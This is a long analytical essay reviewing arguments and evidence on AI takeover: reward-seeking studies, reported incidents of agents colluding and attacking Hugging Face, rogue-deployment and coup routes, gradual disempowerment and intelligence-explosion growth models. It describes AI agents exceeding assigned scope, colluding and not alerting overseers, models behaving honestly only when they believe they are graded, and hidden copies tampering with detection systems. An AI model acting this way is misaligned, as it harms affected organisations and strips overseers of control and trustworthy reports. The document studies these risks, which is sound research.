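Whether an agent would go further depends on its goal and its chance of success. Suppose the expected result is worth V if the agent stays within its limits, W if it takes control, and nothing if it tries and fails. An attempt has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is greater than V/W. A system asked to fix a program might already have a 95% chance of succeeding. Controlling the world could raise that to 100% at most, so an attempt would have to be more than 95% likely to succeed. A system whose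 goal is to produce as many mathematical proofs as possible might produce a thousand times as many by taking over the world's computers, so a chance slightly better than one in a thousand would be enough.

The calculation is crude. It leaves out any penalty for breaking rules, and a system that had really absorbed a rule against seizing control wouldn't make the calculation. Still, it shows why Thorstad's gap is wide for modest tasks and much narrower for goals with no natural stopping point. The gap also narrows as systems become more capable, because their odds of success improve.

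### Why not trade?

Leonard Dung argues in *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment through AI* that by 2100 people will probably be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, and that competition will lead someone to build it. Because alignment looks hard and many groups may build such AI, Dung expects some of the systems to be misaligned. He expects those systems to try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for many misaligned goals.

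One critic objected that this last step would also predict that powerful groups try to conquer the world, since their goals differ from everyone else's, yet very few do. Economists' simplest models of war explain this without assuming any goodwill. War destroys things, so two sides that agree on their chances of winning can usually both do better with a deal. For example, if an AI has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything, fighting is worth 48% of the total to it, so it should prefer a peaceful deal that gives it half.

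Dung gave little weight to the comparison with people, because human groups are only partly indifferent to one another and are badly coordinated. A single agent that was completely indifferent to people and had enough power might well try to take control. Dung conceded that the outcome is hard to predict if the AI systems are disunited or only partly misaligned.

Another participant pointed out that deals fail when the sides disagree about the odds. If an AI is 99% sure of winning and humans put their own chances at 50%, each may demand at least what it expects to gain by fighting, and their demands add up to 149% of what there is to divide. The critic accepted that this could happen, but noted that people misjudge their chances all the time and most of the world is still at peace.

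The trade argument gives people less protection than it seems to. If an AI were almost certain to win a conflict and would lose almost nothing in it, it would have no reason to accept a deal that left people much more than 1% of the world's income. The critic was fairly relaxed about this, because people with even less than that could be rich if the economy had grown enough. The critic also complained that Dung's "disempowerment" covers this outcome as well as poverty and oppression. But people who live well only because an AI would lose more by fighting them no longer decide their own future.

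The critic also doubted that training produces the sort of agent the argument needs. Reinforcement learning selects whatever behaviour scores well without writing a goal into the system, so the system's motives may be as muddled as a person's. Language models also mostly follow instructions as intended. Dung replied that systems that cheat to raise their scores look quite single-minded, and that a model may follow instructions only until it is powerful enough to get approval in some other way. Researchers can partly test this disagreement.

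### What a model does for marks

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts. The grader is often an automatic program, such as a set of tests that code must pass. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls the second habit reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so developers can't use good scores to tell them apart.

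The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They used a language model to write thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader preferred a harmless coding style, such as single quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. They trained one copy of the model under study on this set and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped. If f is the coding style, the measure is:

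gap = (how often the model uses f when the grader wants f and the leadership doesn't) − (how often it uses f when the leadership wants f and the grader doesn't)

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the leadership, and zero for one that ignores both. The researchers ran the same comparison with users and with a fictional EU law in place of the leadership. They didn't just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models often suspect a test and answer accordingly.

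Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tried it on a model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In a second model, which had a weaker tendency to cheat, the gap rose much less, from 2 points to 15.

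The main experiment used four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from early to late in a single training run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader's side grew during the run, while their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. The preference clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

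In another test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then do a job it could finish only with that tool. The early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the job, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. In a second honesty test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, its belief about the grader also made a small difference early in training and a large one late.

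The 87% was close to the rate at which the late snapshot had broken its promise before it saw any fake documents, so most of the effect came from the model becoming honest once it believed that honesty scored well. This is good news for a developer who can grade everything that matters, and bad news otherwise. It also means that a model could pass a safety test because it thinks it is being graded.

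Reward-seeking isn't the same as power-seeking, and these snapshots never went through the safety training that released models get. But a system that seeks high marks has a reason to control whatever awards them, a possibility Højmark and colleagues raise. They also distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Their method can't tell the two apart, though a model with a hidden aim would have no reason to keep behaving well once the graders no longer had control over it.

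A reward-seeker also resembles a goal-complete AI in that its goal is something like an input. When the researchers changed a single belief, it worked towards a new target. But the input was its best guess about the grader, not the user's request.

### How such habits spread

Simple selection explains why training might strengthen reward-seeking. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If training only made the model imitate its successful attempts, the share that involve thinking about the grader would rise to about 12% after one round and pass 50% after about twelve rounds.

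Working out what the grader will reward helps on almost every task, so training would reinforce it more often than a trick that works on only one kind of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it was at the start. The rarer it was, the more variety is required, following a power law.

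This is awkward for developers, who use varied training partly to stop models from learning narrow tricks. It also matters for the first step in Shapira's claim, because varied training is an obvious way to produce a system that can handle any goal.

However, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and found no effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published snapshots from before and after this kind of training. The replication was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces reward-seekers.

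Training can also give a model traits that have little to do with the task. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, teaching Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and say that it wanted to dominate the world. Anthropic attributes this to the model learning what sort of character it is playing, since a character that cheats at coding is likely to have other bad traits. This is the clearest case of training producing an unintended goal that involves power, at least judging by what the model said.

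The same mechanism can also help developers. OpenAI found that using reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train for beneficial traits improved behaviour across dozens of tests. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted when people tried to undo them. A reward-seeker might also do well on such tests, so these results would be more convincing alongside a measurement like Højmark's.

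### Evidence from systems in use

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low" as of July 2026, up from "very low" in its previous assessment. The company considers it unlikely that its models have strong abilities they could use covertly, and very unlikely that they have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they did, it considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

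In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

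On this view, people are fairly safe from current models because the models couldn't carry out a takeover, whether or not they would try. This safety disappears as models become more capable.

Some AI systems have already gone well beyond what anyone asked of them. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a test communicated with one another, and about 700 of them tried to raise their scores by attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

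The agents may have developed collective aims that nobody gave them. According to Axios, some put their own results at risk to help the group. Many recognised that attacking a real company was outside their assignment, and most of those carried on. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. An agent that cared only about passing its own test would have little reason to risk its result for the others.

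The other reading is that the agents were over-eager to finish a task. Training had rewarded them for success, the test was extremely hard, and they kept looking for a way to score well. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were also attacking. The agents also respected some limits. One avoided deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's systems because of the ethical risk, though it kept using its access. Another vetoed a peer's plan to email a real person, and the peer obeyed.

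Anthropic has had smaller incidents too, including four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. These cases look more like mistakes than signs of unintended goals. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, although it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan.

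The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. A mistaken briefing explains less of what happened here, because the institute had switched on internet access deliberately. The model was running without the security safeguards that come with Anthropic's general-release models.

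The over-eager reading fits most of this evidence better, because the agents' reported efforts in the Hugging Face attack were all ultimately aimed at a test score. The sacrifices are the hardest evidence to explain this way. But this reading is less comforting than it sounds, because instrumental convergence doesn't require malice or a love of power. Agents that gain access, allies and secrecy because these help with a score are doing on a small scale what Omohundro predicted.

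The two readings differ on what would stop such agents. If the agents care only about finishing the task, they should lose interest once outside help no longer raises the score, and developers could prevent much of the trouble by changing what they reward. If they have instead come to value the group for its own sake, they would keep working for it after the test was over.

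## Could AI systems actually take control?

METR rated the risk from Anthropic's current models as low mainly because the models couldn't yet carry out a takeover. Whether later systems could do so depends partly on what counts as success.

### What people would have to lose

Much of the writing on AI takeover tries to show that AI could gain a great deal of power, and assumes that humanity would lose power as a result. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that this loss doesn't follow, because "power" can mean either power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, or power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't.

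If someone gains illegitimate power over you, you lose something. A good basketball coach also has power over the team, but it is legitimate and disempowers no one. Power-to, the ability to do things, can increase for many people at once. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and can do more than before, but so can the patients. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power-to, because power-to helps with almost any goal. AI could therefore gain a lot of it without people losing any.

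People would lose out if AI used its new abilities to control them or took resources they needed. Bales separates the possible losses into domination, in which AI illegitimately controls what people do; incapacitation, in which people can no longer get what they need for a good life; and disenfranchisement, in which humans no longer influence the direction of civilisation. These losses don't always occur together. If humans kept most of the Earth and lived well there while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, humanity would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Shapira's prediction that humans will lose power is mainly about disenfranchisement.

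The worst outcomes mostly require an AI with goals that cover long periods and large scales. Bales calls these goals broadly scoped, and one example is producing as many mathematical proofs as possible.

Domination also requires abilities within a certain range, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak AI can't control people, and a very strong one may have no use for their labour and nothing to fear from them. If AI improves gradually, it will probably pass through this zone, unless any system able to control people is already too capable to need them. An AI beyond the zone could still incapacitate people by taking their land and energy.

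Bales ends with ten empirical claims that would support the case for radical disempowerment. Several concern goals, which the previous section covered. The others are that AI systems will be much more capable than people at the relevant tasks, that they will outnumber people, that people will voluntarily hand them a lot of power, that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force will work better for AI than peaceful cooperation, and that AI will gain power in ways that make others lose it. Not all ten have to be true. Bales is sceptical of takeover and considers the existing arguments for the claims speculative, but agrees that the case is fairly strong if the claims hold. The claim about handing over power has become more plausible since 2024 because companies now let AI agents do much of their programming.

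### Starting with the company that builds it

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, helped investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to Platformer, she concluded that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", in a scenario where AI first takes over the company that makes it. Her estimate was mostly about what the agents were inclined to do, such as cooperate and deceive on a large scale. They were far from having the means to run a country.

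The route to takeover begins with a rogue deployment, meaning copies of a model that run on an AI company's computers without the company's knowledge or control. These copies tamper with the systems meant to detect them. The company keeps buying chips and training better models, and the hidden copies try to recruit each new model. As staff hand more of their work to AI, including the development of the next AI, the hidden group gains control over what the company builds. By then, governments and armed forces also depend on the company's models, which may allow the group to seize power by force.

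To begin taking control, AI systems need skill with software and computer security, the ability to stay hidden for months or years, and cooperation among copies and between generations of models, but not superintelligence. Cotra expects frontier agents to be able to set up a rogue deployment by about early 2027, though that is only the first step.

In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity by outnumbering it and controlling more resources. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. However, those copies would have to coordinate against people, and a company still in control can switch them off.

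The route doesn't require a fast takeoff, but it becomes harder the longer it takes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the company has a 10% chance each month of discovering the rogue deployment. The deployment then has about a 53% chance of lasting six months but only an 8% chance of lasting two years. If the monthly chance of discovery is 2%, the two-year figure rises to 62%. So it matters a great deal how well the company monitors its systems and what it does after a discovery. A company that finds one group of hidden copies, deletes it and changes nothing else may have missed another.

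### A few people with obedient AI

People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running. If enough soldiers and officials refuse, the attempt fails. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check.

Tom Davidson and colleagues describe three ways people could use AI to seize power in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only the leader. Someone at an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to them, then wait for the armed forces to adopt those models. A small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons development.

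Replacing most of an army or civil service would take AI that is much more reliable than today's, plus a lot of robots. A secret loyalty needs less of both at first, because someone could plant it in an AI system years before using it. Neither depends on a fast takeoff, but a fast takeoff would make it more likely that one group has sole access to much better AI, since rivals would have less time to catch up.

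An AI-assisted coup doesn't require misaligned AI. A system that does exactly what its user intends is ideal for a coup, so solving alignment in that sense could make the problem worse. But in Bales's terms, a dictator who uses AI to take over hasn't disenfranchised humanity, because a human still makes the decisions. A successful coup would therefore not confirm Shapira's prediction, though it would be terrible for nearly everyone.

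A coup that people attempt with AI's help might still end with AI in control. A commenter on a LessWrong post about *AI-enabled coups* granted that AI systems taking over a country and handing it to the person who had asked for it would be some evidence that alignment was working. But the commenter thought an attempted coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters have to trust AI to carry out the coup and can't easily bring in other people to keep it in check. This is convincing, because keeping the coup secret from its opponents also shields the AI from inspection.

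### Control that drifts away

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without human work and thought, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to take part. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these systems will no longer need people, and people will be less able to steer them.

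Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP in the United States, and Kulveit and colleagues put workers' share of GDP at around 60% for over a century. What people spend their wages on largely determines what companies produce. If wages disappear, companies have less reason to make what people want.

States similarly depend on taxpayers and soldiers. Governments funded by oil revenue can often ignore their citizens, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies, with AI to do its policing, might be able to do the same. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one despite its oil revenue, but its government still needed Norwegians to staff its police, courts and army.

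Culture is the most speculative part of the argument. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI could keep one going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody, hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

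Fixing one system can put more strain on another. If AI takes most jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but people would then rely on the state for their income, and the state would no longer depend on their work or taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment is relative if, for example, the economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people control falls from 100% to 20%. People can then buy twice as much as before, but they no longer direct most of what the economy does. Disempowerment becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford food or housing.

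This route needs AI that can replace people in most jobs at a lower cost. It doesn't need a fast takeoff, a sudden jump in ability, or any AI that wants power, and every system involved could be doing what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may struggle to stop this even if they notice it, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on influencing politics and public opinion, and countries that hold back risk falling behind their rivals. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could well interrupt that progress through strikes, bans or a change of government, while states still need their citizens.

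AI might also help people organise. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* asked whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it. They might also compete to make irreversible threats first, or their less sophisticated clients might reject a complicated deal for fear of a trick. Nobody knows which is more likely, and the answer matters more for whether AI could take control than any forecast of its abilities.

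The hardest claim to establish is that humanity's loss of control would be permanent. The best argument for this is that AI-run security forces could prevent protests and uprisings, which have been people's last resort against governments that ignore them.

### Chips, power stations and hands

AI depends on people to make its chips, maintain its data centers and supply its electricity. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. It would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, refine it into silicon and make chips. In January 2026, Cotra thought AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

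In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics and self-driving cars, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. In about 2020, he visited a company whose delivery robots already worked well and seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere.

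Part of the disagreement is about whether humanoid robots are limited by their AI or their bodies. Cotra suspects the AI, which further progress would improve. Lee points to the human body, which has hands with many touch sensors and fine control, can work for decades, and heals its own cuts.

The number of working robots depends on how long each one lasts, as well as how many are built. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. By the end of the ninth year they will have built over 5 million, which roughly fits Cotra's forecast if millions are enough. But if each robot lasts a week and can't be repaired, only about 49,000 will be working at any one time that year.

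Lee also doubts that AI would have the necessary knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of the know-how is in workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on those skills, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

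Some scenarios are faster. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that superintelligent systems would put their resources into robotics and build a robot economy within months. Cotra also allows that they might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that a sufficiently smart AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades.

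An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself as well. This dependence on people is decent protection against early extinction, but weaker against takeover. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over and keep control while still relying on people for physical work. It could pay them, mislead them or threaten them. It could also exploit the reliance of hospitals, banks and armies on it, since switching it off would hurt whoever did so. Human rulers also depend on other people's labour, and the workers can rarely all stop at once.

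Lee thinks AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra suggested that thousands of people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee thought it would take far more, because people have to be on site when machinery jams, such as at a mine in Chile. The number matters because tens of millions of people are much harder to control than a few thousand.

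Bales's Goldilocks zone also describes this period, when AI still needs human labour and so has a reason both to keep people alive and to control them. The reason to keep people alive would largely disappear at Cotra's later milestone, when every country relies on a fully automated military. She thinks AI systems could then trivially take over if they wanted to.

### Slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think its effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by the technology. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They complain that AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics both imagine a superintelligence that overcomes all such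 obstacles.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies this to takeover. It argues that an AI system will have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone gives it an important one, and that a system that badly misunderstands its instructions will fail in those earlier jobs. This is a good reply to stories in which somebody puts an untested machine in charge of a factory, but it is less convincing for a system that behaves well because it thinks someone is grading it, as the late snapshot of o3 did in the honesty test.

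Cotra replies that the AI industry can adopt AI quickly. It is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and its companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption there by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough. A takeover that began inside an AI company could therefore be well under way before the slowness of other institutions mattered. It would still have to wait for governments and armies to become dependent on AI, and the sceptics' argument is much stronger for those institutions. Their argument is weakest against gradual disempowerment, which could still happen even if it took decades.

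As well as relying on slowness, Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences, including alignment, and they consider resilience the most neglected. A resilient society can absorb a failure and recover from it. For instance, a tax office that could run for a month without AI could switch its AI off if something went wrong. But spare capacity costs money, and Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that keep people in roles AI could fill more cheaply to lose out to competitors. Resilience of this kind would therefore probably need laws or subsidies to survive.

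### Fuses and fixed mounts

The computer engineer who argued with Shapira in the comments on *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* placed more trust in hardware safeguards, such as the water heater's fuse and the robot arm's fixed mount, which don't depend on an AI's goals or intelligence. One self-driving product the engineer had worked on used a simple microcontroller to take control away from the AI model under certain conditions. Cars also have seat belts and airbags, which the model can't override.

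This works best when the danger has to pass through a machine that someone can physically limit. But the engineer also counted approving expenses as a form of authority, and a physical limit such as a fuse can't detect a fraudulent payment. Something has to judge whether the payment makes sense, and given the speed and volume of AI work, that will often be another AI. The engineer's defence also assumed that designers could stop AI models from colluding, or could limit the damage if they did. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated.

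Shapira expected that a goal-complete AI would eventually be a compact program that could run on a laptop, given that the human brain uses only about 12 watts. If so, guarding a few large data centres wouldn't be enough to contain it. Today's frontier models need far more hardware than a laptop, so physical limits are more useful now than they may be later.

### AI against AI

Many people expect that if some AI systems go rogue, plenty of others will side with humanity. Bales similarly notes that even weaker systems under human control could narrow the gap between humanity and the rogue systems, and that people might ally with some AI systems against others.

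Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argues that using AI to fight AI "came up short" in its first real test. The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, roughly as much text as 10,000 novels. They used $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI read the transcripts. The AI analysts sometimes adopted the perspective of the agents they were investigating. One failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. Another suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were plotting.

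The investigators caught that mistake but couldn't be sure of catching every one. Platformer reports that they used the model GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis and couldn't rule out that it had lied to them, though they noticed no specific case.

Still, the test wasn't a complete failure. AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). AI was better at noticing that something was wrong than at judging what the agents had done and why. Noticing a problem is enough to raise an alarm, but a company that suspects its own models of disloyalty also needs to work out what they did and why.

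Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the safeguards on American AI models also hindered Hugging Face's defence, so the company turned to an open Chinese model. Developers could fix this fairly easily by giving trusted defenders fuller access. A monitor that sympathises with the agents it watches would be harder to fix, especially inside an AI company, where the monitor and the agents may be copies of the same model.

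## How fast could AI improve itself?

If AI improves slowly, people have more time to find a rogue deployment or to vote against handing the economy to machines. Shapira expects explosive improvement. The argument for this is about sixty years old, but researchers have only recently turned it into a model with parameters they can try to measure.

### From Good to a growth curve

I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity would also be better at designing machines. He concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

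Even if each machine can design a better successor, the total improvement may be limited. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before (5%, 2.5% and so on), no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early numerical version of the argument that AI could rapidly improve itself, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Computer chips were doubling in speed about every two years. If AI researchers running on those chips took over the work of improving them, each doubling would also double the researchers' speed. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the speed would become infinite after four years. Solomonoff's argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought,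 but chips have needed more and more researchers to keep improving.

Eliezer Yudkowsky treated the question as one about investment, asking how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. People were already arguing over what human evolution, the history of chips and the progress of chess programs implied about the answer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and state which past observations would count against that curve. Most recent work uses a curve borrowed from economics.

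### Doublings that shrink or stretch

The economist Charles Jones published the original version in 1995 to explain how research produces new technology. Applied to AI, A is the quality of the software, such as how much useful work it gets out of a given chip, and R is research effort. Then:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the software improves. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves half as fast for the same effort.

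With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so R rises in proportion to A:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. With β = 0.5, that is about 93% as long if λ = 0.6 and about 107% as long if λ = 0.4.

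Suppose the software takes four and a half months to become twice as good. If λ is 0.6, it becomes a thousand times better in a little under three years, and by then it is doubling twice as fast as at the start. If λ is 0.4, the same gain takes just over five years, and by then each doubling takes twice as long as at the start. But after one year the software has doubled 2.8 times in the faster case and 2.5 times in the slower one, so people living through it could easily fail to tell which case they were in.

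Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how sharply depends on the difference between λ and β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, uses 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. If both exponents were half as large, r would still be about 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up would take 32 months. A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas these models usually assume that λ is at most 1.

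### Why the curve can't reach infinity

When λ is 0.6, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.2, then 3.9, and infinitely many of them fit within 67 months. The formula therefore gives infinitely good software in less than six years.

This is an artefact of the model. The formula has no ceiling, although r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of what computers can do. It also treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain went back into research instantly. In reality it takes time to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls this the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so A never becomes infinite.

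A takeoff could still be fast without A ever becoming infinite. Suppose, as a deliberately extreme case, that every generation takes three months and adds the square of the current A to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first year, and passes 3 million three months later.

Ord finds it plausible that AI software would improve in phases. It first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. The growth rate then rises as AI takes over the research and each new generation takes less time to develop. Once that time stops shrinking, growth is exponential again, but much faster, until it reaches a limit. That limit might be far below the greatest possible intelligence, because the best possible neural network could still be much worse than some other design, and there may be too little training data for some skills.

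The generation time varies greatly with what the AI is improving. Ord's software examples range from seconds, for the program that surrounds a model and gives it tools, to months, for pretraining, the first stage of training. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the rest improves too. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. At that rate, a takeoff lasting only a few months would need either enormous gains in each generation or a way to improve a model without retraining it from the beginning.

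Companies can get around the delay by training a finished model further, and more efficient methods reach a given ability sooner. Daniel Eth and Forethought's Tom Davidson point out in a 2025 paper that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient. Future runs could therefore become steadily shorter, though nobody knows by how much.

What A measures also matters. An AI's average time between mistakes would become infinite if it stopped making them, but its accuracy would only have risen to 100%. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. Ord notes that an infinite horizon would just mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses, and the system could still be worse than people at learning on the job or coming up with new ideas.

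### Twenty million researchers sharing the same chips

The 17-month calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when AI first takes over the research, which could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million given the uncertainty, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ now. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current models.

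If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, a λ of 0.6 would mean it progressed about 250 times as fast. That is hard to believe, mainly because the researchers would need chips to test their ideas, and the company would have no more chips than before.

Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function that combines two inputs. With equal weight on research labour L and on chips for experiments K, it is:

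R = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips without limit if ρ is above zero, but only up to a point if ρ is below zero. If everything starts at 1 and K stays there, then for negative ρ, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows, and R approaches (½)^(1/ρ). Unlimited labour therefore at most doubles research effort when ρ = −1, and multiplies it by up to 32 when ρ = −0.2.

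Research effort gets close to its 32-fold ceiling only with an enormous increase in labour. A hundred times as much labour raises effort about sixfold, and a million times as much raises it about 24-fold. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold rise in effort makes progress eight times as fast, whereas a doubling makes it only 1.5 times as fast. In either case, progress later slows because ideas get harder to find and effort can't keep rising to compensate. A compute bottleneck can therefore prevent a lasting explosion but still allow a large burst of faster progress.

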